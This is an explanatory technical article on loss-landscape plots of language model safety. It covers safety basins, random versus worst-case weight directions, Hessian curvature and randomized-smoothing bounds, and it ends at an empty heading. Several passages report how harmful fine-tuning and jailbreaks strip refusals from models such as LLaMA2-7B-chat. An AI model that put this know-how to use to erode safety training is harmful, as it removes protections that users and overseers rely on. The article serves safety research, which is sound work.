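# Loss-landscape plots of language model safety: how they are built and what they can show

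## What a safety landscape plot shows and how it is made

A safety landscape plot shows how a language model's safety changes as researchers alter its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The horizontal axis gives the size of the alteration, with the original model at zero. The vertical axis gives a safety score, usually the share of harmful requests that the altered model does not refuse. These plots date from 2024. Researchers use them to argue that safety training leaves a model inside a stable region of possible weights, and to predict which models will lose the effects of that training most easily when trained further.

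### Weights, safety training and fine-tuning

A language model is a function that takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. To write an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. LLaMA2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has about seven billion weights in roughly two hundred matrices. One can treat these weights as the coordinates of a single point in a space with seven billion axes. Every model of the same design is a point in this weight space, and changing a model's weights moves it some distance in some direction.

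Developers set a model's weights in stages. Pretraining adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text fluently, but it has not been trained to decline harmful requests. Safety training, or alignment, adjusts the weights again with example answers or human ratings, so that the model declines requests such as one for a tutorial on spreading computer viruses. These answers, called refusals, tend to contain stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request", which makes them easy to count.

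Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, usually to fit a finished model to one job. It can quickly undo safety training. *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2024) reported that a few adversarially designed examples are enough. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng, Chen and colleagues measured the effect on LLaMA2-7B-chat, the safety-trained version of LLaMA2-7B. They used the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that the model does not refuse. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the ASR on 520 harmful prompts from 0.2% to 85.2%.

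Results like this suggest that a safety-trained model is at a sharp point in weight space, where any small change to its weights would make it unsafe. Safety landscape plots offer a way to check this.

### Building a plot

Every plot needs a centre, a particular set of weights θ. For most safety plots this is the released chat model.

The next step is to choose a direction d, a list of numbers with one entry for each weight. To make a random direction, a program draws each entry independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, then rescales the entries for each weight matrix so that their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) equals the matrix's norm. The other common choice for d is the difference between two models' weights, θ′ − θ, which makes the line run from one model to the other.

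The altered model at step size α has the weights

θ(α) = θ + α·d

Suppose a model has a single matrix with two weights, 3 and 4, so its norm is 5. The program samples the direction (1, −1) and rescales it to norm 5, which gives (3.54, −3.54). At α = 0.1 the altered weights are (3.35, 3.65), and at α = −0.1 they are (2.65, 4.35). Both altered models are a distance of 0.5 from the original, a tenth of its norm. In a real language model, the program does this for every matrix.

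Nobody trains the models along this line. Each is the original plus a measured dose of noise, and the researcher loads it, tests it and discards it. The test is the same everywhere: the altered model answers a fixed list of harmful prompts, and a judge, meaning a rule or a second model, labels each answer as a refusal or not. If S is the share of answers that are not refusals, the plot is the curve

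f(α) = S(θ + α·d)

To plot a surface, the researcher adds a second direction e, computes f(α, β) = S(θ + α·d + β·e) on a grid, and shows the result as height or colour. The two directions should be perpendicular, or the axes would partly repeat each other. Random directions are very nearly perpendicular. Peng and colleagues give √(2/(πn)) for the typical cosine of the angle between two random directions in n dimensions, which is about 0.00001 for seven billion weights. Directions taken from the difference between two models may not be close to perpendicular, so the researcher has to subtract the overlap first. The resulting line or plane is a slice of weight space.

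### From training loss to refusals

The technique is about a decade older than its use for safety. In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) asked whether training has to get around obstacles. They computed the training loss (the error that training reduces) at points (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ on the straight line between a network's weights before training, θ₀, and after it, θ₁. Across seven models, the loss mostly fell smoothly from θ₀ to θ₁, but one image network had a low barrier and one generative model had a second, worse minimum.

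Goodfellow and colleagues found that a model with two weights reproduces the main features. Let y = w₁·w₂·x, and train it to output 1 when x = 1, so that the loss is (1 − w₁w₂)². On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the loss is 1 at the start, 0.56 halfway and 0 at the end, nearly level at first and then falling. A straight line can also mislead. The weights (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, as does every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 that connects them. But the midpoint of the straight line between them, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of 0.32, so a plot along that line shows a hill between two solutions that a level path connects. They found such a hill when they plotted the line between two solutions of this model.

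Their optimistic picture of training did not hold for larger problems. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) concluded that it describes the easy case of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In larger settings, the straight line from the weights after only 16 training steps to the trained weights crosses a barrier of higher loss.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, developed the method into the procedure described above, which places a trained network at the centre and plots loss along random directions, on high-resolution planes as well as lines. They also rescaled the directions, because otherwise a network with large weights looks flatter than an equivalent network with small ones. They still plotted only training loss, for image classifiers.

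Peng and colleagues kept the geometry of loss-landscape plots but put chat models at the centre and replaced training loss with a count of refusals on the vertical axis. Training loss is an average that changes slightly with any slight change in the weights, but a refusal count changes only when the judge classifies some answer differently. The model can therefore change considerably across a flat stretch of a safety plot.

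### The 2024 experiments

Their first plot showed the attack success rate (ASR) along a line from LLaMA2-7B to LLaMA2-7B-chat. As expected, the ASR was far lower at the chat model than at the pretrained one, but it also stayed level near the chat model. This surprised them because fine-tuning easily breaks such models, so they looked for the same flatness in random directions.

The experiments used four open-weight chat models of seven or eight billion weights: Meta's LLaMA2-7B-chat and LLaMA3-8B-instruct, Vicuna-7B (version 1.5), and Mistral-7B-instruct (version 0.2). The prompts were the first 80 from the "Harmful Behaviors" list in AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained none of the phrases on a list of refusals. Decoding was greedy, meaning the model always emitted its most probable next token, so a repeat run would give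 the same answers. Each axis had 20 steps, and α ran from −0.5 to 0.5 because the models stopped working once the change to their weights exceeded half the weights' own norm. Each model ran with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, except LLaMA3, which had no default and used LLaMA2's.

The amount of computation required explains much about the design. A line needs about 20 altered models, which at 80 prompts each makes 1,600 answers. A plane needs 20 × 20 = 400 models and 32,000 answers. A seven-billion-weight model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so one plane requires writing about 5.6 terabytes of altered weights into memory. Halving the grid spacing quadruples the totals for a plane, and using all 520 prompts multiplies the number of answers by 6.5. Peng and colleagues confirmed that lines and planes gave the same ranking of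 the four models, then used lines for most comparisons.

All four models showed the same shape. Near the centre, the ASR stays at about its original level, and beyond some distance safety collapses in a drop that the team compares to a step function. They named the central region a safety basin because it has a flat floor and steep walls on a graph of ASR. The basin's depth and width varied between models, and LLaMA2-13B-chat had a wider one than the 7B version. The drop may be less abrupt than a step function, because 20 steps between −0.5 and 0.5 put the grid points 0.05 apart, and a plot at this resolution cannot distinguish a sudden jump from a slope that spans a twentieth of the model's norm.

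The answers themselves make the curve easier to read. The team printed what LLaMA2-7B-chat wrote at five points along one random direction, for a simple arithmetic question and for a request to write a virus tutorial:

| α | Arithmetic question | Virus tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | gibberish | gibberish |
| −0.25 | correct | complies, fluently |
| 0 | correct | refuses |
| 0.25 | calls the question unclear, gives no total | refuses |
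| 0.5 | gibberish | gibberish |

The model can behave very differently on the two sides of a single line. At −0.25 it no longer refuses but can still do arithmetic, and at 0.25 the reverse is true. At both ends of the line it outputs noise, which the keyword rule scores as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase.

The team also fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples for five rounds and plotted the checkpoint from each round on the same plane. Each round moved the model further from the centre until it was outside the basin. When they mixed in 100 safe examples, the model stayed inside the basin, with an ASR of 0.2%. The system prompt also affected the plots, sometimes drastically. Without its system prompt, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 fell from 74 to 21 on VISAGE, the team's score for average basin depth. When the team replaced plain harmful requests with jailbreaks,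 prompts built to get past a particular model's refusals, some slightly altered copies of LLaMA2 resisted better than the original. This is at most weak evidence, because the test used only six prompts, four of which worked on the unaltered model.

### Is the basin special to safety?

Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. They altered LLaMA2-7B-chat along one random direction and scored it on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models: abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy. The scores changed gradually, without a flat floor or a sudden edge. This evidence is thin, since it comes from one model and one direction. The results also don't quite match their summary, in which capability peaks at the original weights. In algebra there was another peak at α = 0.2, and in foreign policy the altered model did slightly better at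 α = 0.15 than at the original weights.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) came to a different view in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*. They studied newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and found basins for capability too. In their account, pretraining creates a wide basin of basic capability, and later training creates smaller basins inside it for particular skills such as mathematics, coding and safety. Leaving the outer basin destroys the basic capability and the particular skills together. The version for the ICLR 2026 conference, *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, adds that the basins grow with model size. It also finds that the large models are stable along random directions, but that the landscape is consistently sharp along worst-case directions, which an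 optimizer picks to do as much damage as possible.

Chen and colleagues are probably right. They tested models of a range of sizes, while Peng and colleagues plotted capability for only one model, and research outside safety also supports their view. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the weights of Qwen2.5 models and scored the results on ordinary tasks. Some of the altered models beat the original, and the share that did so rose with model size. This is hard to explain if capability peaks at the trained weights.

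*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a follow-up, qualifies the finding slightly. It describes a search that tried 300 random alterations per noise scale, kept the 20 that did best on one set of questions, and retested them on another. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the search found real improvements in 12 of 18 models, but on average only about a fifth of the 20 held up in the retest.

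### Later use

Papers on safer fine-tuning now routinely include this plot. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses it to compare Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after four kinds of fine-tuning, over the same range of −0.5 to 0.5, and reports that the method it proposes gives the broadest and deepest basin.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, averaged over 100 random directions, where Peng and colleagues had used three. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 harmless instructions, chosen by the size of the gradient each one produces. Training on the examples with the largest gradients narrowed the basin, raised the ASR from 2.1% to 18.4% and lowered VISAGE from 78.5 to 48.8. With mid-sized gradients, the basin kept roughly its width, the ASR rose only to 5.8% and VISAGE fell to 65.5. The ordering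 was the same for Llama-3.1-8B. These VISAGE scores can't be compared directly with the 2024 ones, because Bach and colleagues set the range of α separately for each model.

Other work has questioned the plot or used a different approach. *AsFT* (2025) examines whether the basin is equally wide in every direction and defines a "narrow safety basin" whose width depends on the direction. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to identify the individual weights that matter most for safety. It estimates the effect of a small change to a weight by multiplying the size of the change by the slope of the safety score along that weight.

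The refusal plots in these studies come from open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, none with more than 32 billion weights. The method needs the weights, so nobody outside the companies can plot a closed model. Given the trend with size, it is reasonable to guess that the much larger models of 2026 have the same kind of basins.

Anyone who reads a safety landscape plot, old or new, needs to know how its makers settled the following:

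- the direction: random, towards another model, or found by a search for damage
- the centre, and for a line between two models, both endpoints
- the unit of length, either α as a fraction of each matrix's norm or a plain noise level σ for every weight, along with the range and the spacing of the grid
- the coordinates, since different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs (in some networks one can multiply one layer by 10 and divide the next by 10) and the same α then means a different change
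- the safety score, which includes the prompts, the system prompt and chat format, the decoding rule and the judge
- the amount of sampling: how many prompts and how many directions stand behind each point

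## What random directions sample and what they miss

Most safety landscape plots run along random directions, so their value as evidence depends on how much of weight space a random direction explores. For a model with seven billion weights, a random direction gives an accurate average over all directions but almost no information about any other particular direction.

### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

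The formula that Peng and colleagues give for the typical cosine between two random directions, √(2/(πn)), is short to derive. Take two random directions u and v, each rescaled to length 1, so that the cosine of the angle between them is the sum of the products of their entries. Independent Gaussian entries favour no direction in space, so one can rotate the axes until u lies along the first one, and the cosine becomes the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. For large n the coordinate behaves like a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The average size of such a number, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or 0.80, times its standard deviation. Hence

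average |cos(u, v)| ≈ √(2/(πn))

For n = 7 billion, √n is about 83,700 and the average cosine is 0.0000095, which corresponds to an angle about 0.0005 degrees from a right angle. The chance of a cosine above 0.0001, more than eight standard deviations out, is less than one in a quadrillion.

Rescaling each matrix's part of the direction (layer-wise normalization) raises the typical cosine slightly, because matrices with large weights then count for more than their share of the entries. Even if a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the size of an attention matrix in LLaMA2-7B, held practically all of the model's norm, the typical cosine would be only 0.0002.

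*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* also treats its two axes as perpendicular because the space is high-dimensional, but its loss surfaces use directions informed by gradients (the slopes of the loss) instead of purely random ones. The argument is weaker for these directions. Independent random draws have nothing connecting them, but two directions built from gradients of the same loss could have a large component in common. Computing their inner product would show whether they do.

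The same formula limits what a random direction can detect. Since u can be any fixed direction, it can be the one along which harmful fine-tuning moves the model, and a random step puts only about a hundred-thousandth of its length along that direction. Drawing more directions helps only slowly, because k random directions together capture on average k/n of the squared length of a fixed one. That is about 4 parts in 10 billion for three directions and 1.4 parts in 100 million for the 100 that Bach and colleagues averaged over. Capturing 1% would take 70 million directions.

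*AsFT* criticises the early basin work for treating weight space as isotropic, meaning the same in every direction. If it were, any line would do as well as any other. The paper reports that a model tolerates much larger changes along the direction that safety training took than along a harmful one.

### The curvature a random line shows

Curvature is the rate at which a slope changes, and it decides whether a plot looks flat or sharp near its centre. Suppose L is a smooth loss, such as the negative log-likelihood of a refusal, and t is the distance moved along a unit direction u. For small t,

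L(θ + t·u) ≈ L(θ) + t·s + ½·t²·κ(u)

where s is the slope along u and κ(u) is the curvature. At a minimum the slope is zero, and only the curvature is left.

All the curvatures at a point come from one table of numbers, the Hessian H. It has a row and a column for every weight, and each entry is the rate at which the slope along one weight changes as another weight changes. One can always find n perpendicular axes, the eigenvectors of H, on which the off-diagonal entries vanish. The curvatures along these axes are the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. If cᵢ is the cosine of the angle between u and the i-th axis, then

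κ(u) = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λₙcₙ²

The squared cosines add up to 1, so κ(u) is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. For a random u each squared cosine averages 1/n, by the argument used above, and so

average κ(u) = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)/n = tr(H)/n

The trace tr(H), the sum of the diagonal entries of H, equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The curvature along a random line is therefore, on average, the mean eigenvalue.

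Suppose a model with 7 billion weights has 100 steep axes with curvature 10,000 and is perfectly flat along all the others. The trace is 1,000,000, so the mean eigenvalue is 1,000,000 / 7,000,000,000, or about 0.00014. If the curvature stays constant, a step along a random direction has to be about 118 units long to raise the loss by 1, while a step of 0.014 units is enough along a steep axis. A plot in random directions would show a wide, flat valley but not the steep rise in loss along those 100 axes.

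The example has a few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero, which is the pattern earlier studies described, as Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*. They found that the eigenvalues of well-trained networks, including language models, instead follow a power law, so they decrease gradually from large to small. This hardly changes the conclusion. If the k-th largest eigenvalue were 10,000/k, for instance, the mean over 7 billion weights would be 0.00003, even lower than in the example.

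A refusal count has no Hessian because it changes in steps, but it depends on a smooth quantity, the model's margin. For a single harmful prompt, the margin is the log-probability that the model starts a refusal minus the log-probability that it starts to comply. The model refuses as long as the margin is positive. Let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights, ‖g‖ its length, and n the number of weights. A short step of length r changes the margin by r·‖g‖ along the steepest direction, but typically by only r·‖g‖/√n along a random one. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random step has to be about 84,000 times as long as the steepest one to change the margin by the same amount. A refusal plot can therefore have a wide flat floor even if the model stops refusing very close to the centre in some other direction.

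### Saddles that look like minima

A surface is convex if it curves upward, or is flat, in every direction at every point. Every slice through a convex surface is convex, so a single non-convex slice proves that the whole surface is not convex. Convex slices, however, do not prove that the surface is convex. Li and colleagues warn that line plots in particular make non-convexity hard to see. In addition to plotting the loss, they computed the most negative eigenvalues of the Hessian around each trained network and drew them as a heat map.

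*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* explains the asymmetry by describing the curvatures in a random plane as weighted averages of the curvatures of the full surface. A negative curvature in the plane therefore means that the full surface has at least one negative curvature, but positive curvatures in the plane mean only that the positive ones outweighed any negative ones in the average.

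The same asymmetry applies to recent plots. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) examines small networks trained to solve differential equations. In random planes, the loss looked convex around the trained weights but showed saddle points around the random starting weights. A saddle point is a level spot from which the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. The saddles are real features of the full surface, but the convexity may only reflect the average curvature across directions.

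Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, worked out how often a random plane shows a saddle that is there. They take a point where the slope is zero and draw the surface L(θ + αη + βδ), where η and δ are random Gaussian directions without rescaling. In the plane the Hessian shrinks to four numbers: the curvature A along η, the curvature C along δ, and a mixed term B that appears twice. The largest and smallest curvatures in the plane are

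κ± = ½·(A + C ± √(4B² + (A − C)²))

The plane shows a saddle only if κ₊ and κ₋ have opposite signs. A and C each average tr(H), and B averages zero. The average is tr(H) rather than tr(H)/n because the directions have length about √n instead of 1. If the positive eigenvalues of H outweigh the negative ones by enough, κ₊ and κ₋ are both positive and the saddle looks like a minimum.

They tested this on artificial surfaces with known curvature. The first had equal numbers of eigenvalues at +1 and −1, which should be the easiest saddle to see. They estimate that a random plane still misses it about 25% of the time. Their formula treats κ₊ and κ₋ as independent, but they can't be, because κ₊ is never smaller than κ₋. Without that assumption, a random plane in high dimensions misses the saddle with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%.

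The order of averaging also changes the result. Averaging A, B and C over many planes before computing the curvatures makes the balanced saddle look flat, whereas computing the curvatures in each plane first and then averaging them preserves both the upward and downward curvature. Averaging safety curves over directions before looking at their shape can similarly cancel out the differences between them.

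A modest imbalance makes the saddle almost invisible. With 1,000 eigenvalues at +1 and 800 at −1, only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes had curvatures of opposite sign. (The Hessian that Böttcher and Wheeler print has 900 downward axes, but the loss function they define gives 800. With 900 the saddle would be visible in roughly a fifth of planes, so 800 must be the number they simulated.)

A language model could be much more lopsided than this. If the earlier model with 100 axes of curvature 10,000 had one more axis with curvature −10,000, the loss would fall along that axis as steeply as it rises along each of the 100. The chance that a random plane would show this as a saddle is 2 to the power −49.5, or about one in 800 trillion.

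The team also ran the comparison on trained image classifiers, whose Hessians were too large to write out. They found the eigenvectors with the most positive and most negative eigenvalues using a standard method that multiplies the Hessian by a vector without storing it. These eigenvalues were 5,007.9 and −16.4 for ResNet-56, which has 855,770 weights, and 1,937.5 and −109.1 for DenseNet-121, which has about 7 million. Random planes with Li and colleagues' filter-wise normalization showed both networks at the bottom of a bowl, while planes along the two extreme eigenvectors showed saddles. In DenseNet-121, moving 0.2 along the axis with the negative eigenvalue cut the training loss to less than a tenth of its value at the centre, lower than anything in the random plane. The lowest point in the eigenvector plane did badly on test images, so it would not have been a better classifier.

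Böttcher and Wheeler object to Li and colleagues' explanation of such pictures, arguing that the plotted curvatures are weighted averages of the Hessian's entries, not its eigenvalues. The objection looks mistaken. Each of κ₊ and κ₋ is the curvature along some direction in the plane, and the formula for κ(u) above shows that the curvature along any direction is a weighted average of eigenvalues, once the directions are rescaled to length 1. The two descriptions differ only in the choice of axes. The dispute does not affect their measurements, and both teams agree that a random plane can look convex where the surface is not.

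Random lines are good for estimating the trace of the Hessian. Böttcher and Wheeler fitted a parabola to the loss along random lines, over steps from −0.05 to 0.05, and recovered the trace of their artificial surfaces about as quickly as Hutchinson's method, the usual estimator, which needs products of the Hessian with random vectors. They advise against using the flatness of a random plot to predict how well a network will do on new data. Using a random plot to judge a model's resistance to fine-tuning has the same problem, because fine-tuning follows a gradient, while the plot averages over directions chosen without regard to any gradient.

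### What agreement between directions proves

One way to check a plot is to draw another random direction and compare. Peng and colleagues did this for LLaMA2-7B-chat, sampling random directions, eight in total, until the average VISAGE score settled. The average over three was already close to the average over eight, so they used three from then on.

This is a sound way to decide how many directions the average needs, which is what they used it for. It can't show that the directions cover the surroundings of the model, because random directions would give similar results whether or not dangerous directions exist. In the example with 100 steep axes, the curvature along a random direction has a standard deviation of √(2/100), or 14%, of its mean. Three random directions would typically give values between 0.00012 and 0.00016, and so would a fourth. Adding one more steep axis would raise the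 mean by 1%, which is too little to notice against a spread of 14%. The three directions would still give similar values even if refusals disappeared immediately along that extra axis.

Plots along different random directions can still disagree. The slope along a random direction is as likely to be negative as positive, and at larger steps, what breaks first depends on which direction was drawn. This is why LLaMA2-7B-chat could lose its refusals on one side of a line and its arithmetic on the other. But we can learn little about rare directions from this variation among ordinary ones, and nothing from its absence.

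Chen and colleagues went beyond comparing curves and tested statistically how often random directions keep the basin. They counted the sampled directions that did, then used the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to put limits on an unknown proportion, to get a lower bound on the share of all random directions that would. They report that over 90% of directions keep the basin.

When every tested direction passes, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a share p of random directions keeps the basin. The chance that N independent draws all do so is p to the power N. The usual 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its lower end is the p for which that chance is 2.5%, which is the N-th root of 0.025:

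| Random directions tested, all passing | Lower bound on the share that passes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29% |
| 8 | 63% |
| 36 | 90% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% |

If three random directions agree, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 29% of random directions behave the same way. (The one-sided bound is 37%.) By this standard, three or eight directions are weak evidence even about typical directions, and Chen and colleagues' test is an improvement.

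The proportion it bounds is a share of random draws, however, and the directions that matter can make up practically none of them. In 7 billion dimensions, the probability that a random direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with a given direction, which allows an angle of up to 84 degrees, is a decimal point followed by about 15 million zeros. Even if every direction that close to the one a harmful fine-tuning run takes destroyed the model's refusals, the share of safe random directions would still round to 100% at any practical precision. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that random vectors miss sparse descent directions, and the sharp worst-case directions they found by optimization are examples.

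The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the steps in its test, which it measures by the noise level σ. The main text and an appendix both give the figure of over 90% at σ = 0.01, but later parts of the paper use 0.003. The appendix says the later experiments used 0.03, yet the test it describes went no higher than 0.003. The conflict disappears if someone misplaced a decimal point, so that 0.01 should be 0.001 and 0.03 should be 0.003. The coding score supports this explanation, since it is already zero at 0.006 and a basin that holds for every skill therefore can't reach 0.01. The difference is large, because noise of 0.01 on 7 billion weights has a norm of about 840, compared with 84 for noise of 0.001.

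### A bound that covers every direction

Chen and colleagues have a better answer to the worry about rare directions than the test over random ones. They prove a theorem that holds for every direction, including the worst, using a technique called randomized smoothing. It replaces the model by a cloud of noisy copies. For each copy, one adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and gives the result a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful prompts it refuses. The average score over all possible noise is the smoothed score G(θ). Now move the centre of the cloud by any change δ whatsoever, of length ‖δ‖. The theorem guarantees

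G(θ + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(G(θ)) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into the matching x.

Moving the centre by δ shifts the whole cloud. The noise perpendicular to δ has the same distribution before and after the shift, so only the noise along δ matters, and it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given starting score, the largest possible loss occurs when a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates safe models from unsafe ones and the centre moves toward the unsafe side. If 90% of the cloud starts on the safe side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the centre. Shifting the centre by 1.28σ puts it on the boundary, so only half the copies are safe.

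With σ = 0.003 and a smoothed score of 0.9, that distance is 1.28 × 0.003, or 0.0038. The guaranteed score is 83% at a distance of 0.001, 50% at 0.0038 and 2% at 0.01. The noise is much longer, with a norm of σ·√n = 0.003 × 83,700, or about 251. Chen and colleagues give the size of the basin as 250.99. So the model keeps 90% of its score after random changes of length 251, but the guarantee against a chosen change falls to 50% at a distance about 65,000 times smaller.

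The gap comes from the same factor of √n that separates random steps from steepest steps along a margin. Noise of total length 251 moves the model by only about 0.003 in any given direction, so surviving it shows that the model can survive a deliberate move of about 0.003.

Ordinary rounding can move a model's weights farther than 0.0038. If the weights are around 0.01, storing them in half precision, the more precise of the two common two-byte formats, changes each one by about 0.000002. Over 7 billion weights, these errors add up to a distance of about 0.18, nearly 50 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to 50%. In practice rounding does no harm, because its errors are close to random. The theorem also has to cover errors that combine to cause harm, and it guarantees almost nothing against them at this distance.

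The guaranteed distance grows in proportion to the noise level σ. Guaranteeing a score of 50% at a distance of 1, starting from 90%, would require σ = 0.78, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments the coding score has already collapsed at σ = 0.006.

The 50% point rises slowly with the smoothed score. With σ = 0.003, it is 0.0070 for a score of 99% and 0.0093 for a score of 99.9%. The smoothed score also can't be computed exactly, so one has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies, which brings back the Clopper-Pearson bound. If three of three copies refuse a single prompt, the smoothed score for that prompt could be as low as 29%, and the theorem guarantees nothing above 50% even at the centre. If 100 of 100 refuse, the 50% point is at 0.0054. A billion refusals out of a billion would move it only to about 0.017.

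The conference version of the paper, published as *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2026), presents the theory as a limit on the damage that any fine-tuning can do, including adversarial fine-tuning. The math is correct, but with these numbers the limit only constrains fine-tuning runs that barely change the model's weights.

The theorem also covers only the noise-averaged score, while a user runs a single model. One set of weights can behave badly even if nearby weights behave well on average. The jailbreaks that failed on slightly altered copies of LLaMA2-7B-chat come close to an example. Peng and colleagues suggest defending against these jailbreaks by adding noise to the weights before the model generates each answer. A developer who did this would be running the averaged system, so the theorem would apply to what users encounter. Peng and colleagues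 add that an attacker could respond by designing prompts against several noisy copies at once. For open-weight models, the defence is easier to avoid, because whoever fine-tunes the model also decides whether to add the noise.

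## Lines drawn between models and directions chosen by search

A random line passes nowhere near the weights that fine-tuning produces, so researchers who want those weights in the plot have to choose the direction deliberately. They either draw the line through existing models or use an optimizer to search for a damaging direction. The result then depends on which models or which search they used, and on how far the line extends beyond the models.

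### The line between two models

Interpolation mixes the weights of two models of the same design. For models θ and θ′,

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ + α·θ′ = θ + α·(θ′ − θ)

The line between two models with weights θ and θ′ is θ + α(θ′ − θ), which gives the first model at α = 0 and the second at α = 1. At α = 0.3, every weight is 70% of its value in θ plus 30% of its value in θ′. Values of α outside the range from 0 to 1 give points on the line beyond the two models. For example, α = −0.5 starts at θ and moves away from θ′ by half the distance between the two.

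On a line between two models, a step of 0.1 covers a tenth of the way to θ′, which is a small change if the models are closely related and a large one if they are not. On a random axis, a step of 0.1 is a tenth of each matrix's norm, because Peng and colleagues apply layer-wise normalization only to random directions. Their two kinds of curve therefore can't share an axis, although both label the step size α.

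What the curve shows also depends on which two models the line connects. The line from LLaMA2-7B to LLaMA2-7B-chat includes everything that changed between them, so it reflects the ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation as well as refusals. A line from the chat model to a copy fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples reflects a much narrower change, the effect of those examples.

The shape of the curve may not show how hard it was to get from one end to the other. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2022) varied the data, initialization, optimizer and architecture, and compared the loss along the line from initial to trained weights with the network's final performance. The shape of the line did not indicate how test accuracy changed, and they doubt that the presence or absence of a barrier is necessarily related to how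 well training went. Their experiments measured loss and accuracy, not refusals, but a safety curve along such a line still needs independent evidence before anyone reads a smooth descent as a sign that safety is easy to undo, or a hill as a sign that it is protected.

### A system prompt that counts as a refusal

Peng and colleagues measured safety along the line from the base model to the chat model twice, once with LLaMA2's chat template (the markers and system prompt that surround a user's message) and once with plain text completion. The chat model was much safer than the base model both times, but with the template the base model's attack success rate (ASR) was below 100%, which is odd for a model without safety training.

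This happens because the base model often repeats the system prompt, which talks about safety, and the keyword rule counts the repeated text as a refusal. A base model that copies the prompt for 30 of 80 requests and complies with the other 50 would have an ASR of 62.5%, even though it refused none of them.

This also affects the middle of the line. Some mixture of the two models may no longer copy the prompt but not yet refuse, which would give it a higher ASR than the base model. The plot would then show a hill unrelated to safety. Removing the template does not solve the problem, because the chat model then runs in a format that its safety training did not use.

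The flat stretch next to the chat model, which led the team to look for basins, is more reliable than the height of the base end or the point where the curve begins to fall. It appeared with the chat template, at the end of the line where real refusals are most likely. Using a judge that assesses the content of the answers, or printing a few answers from each part of the line, would show whether the curve is accurate.

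Chen et al. avoid the problem by leaving base models out of their landscapes, arguing that these models can't hold a conversation and no benchmark can score them. Peng et al. point out that lines from an aligned model to its fine-tuned copies don't have this confound, because the template and system prompt are the same at both ends.

### A plane through three models

Three models determine a plane. Take the aligned model θ as the origin, with θ′ and θ″ as two fine-tuned copies. The two differences are

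d₁ = θ′ − θ and d₂ = θ″ − θ

These usually overlap, so Peng and colleagues use the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from d₂ the part that already lies along d₁:

d̂₂ = d₂ − (d₁·d₂ / ‖d₁‖²)·d₁

They then multiply d̂₂ by ‖d₁‖/‖d̂₂‖, which makes both axes equally long.

Suppose the first copy differs from the aligned model by d₁ = (3, 4) and the second by (2, 1). The inner product of these differences is 10 and ‖d₁‖² is 25, so the overlap is 0.4 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting the overlap from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. Rescaling it to length 5, the length of d₁, gives (4, −3). The second copy is at α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, since 0.4 × (3, 4) + 0.2 × (4, −3) = (2, 1).

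The second copy lies off the β axis because its change overlaps with the first copy's. Its β coordinate is 0.2, since rescaling made the remainder, the part of its change that doesn't overlap, five times longer. If two fine-tuning runs move the model in similar directions, the remainder is short and the rescaling stretches it a lot.

In the published plane, θ′ is LLaMA2-7B-chat after five rounds of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and θ″ is the same model after ten rounds on those examples plus 100 safe ones. The plot gives the true ASR at these two points and at the origin, which is the original model, because all three models lie exactly in the plane. Those three values could be measured without a plot, but the plot also gives the ASR between them, which shows whether θ″ and the original model lie in one connected region of low ASR.

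### Training paths on a plot

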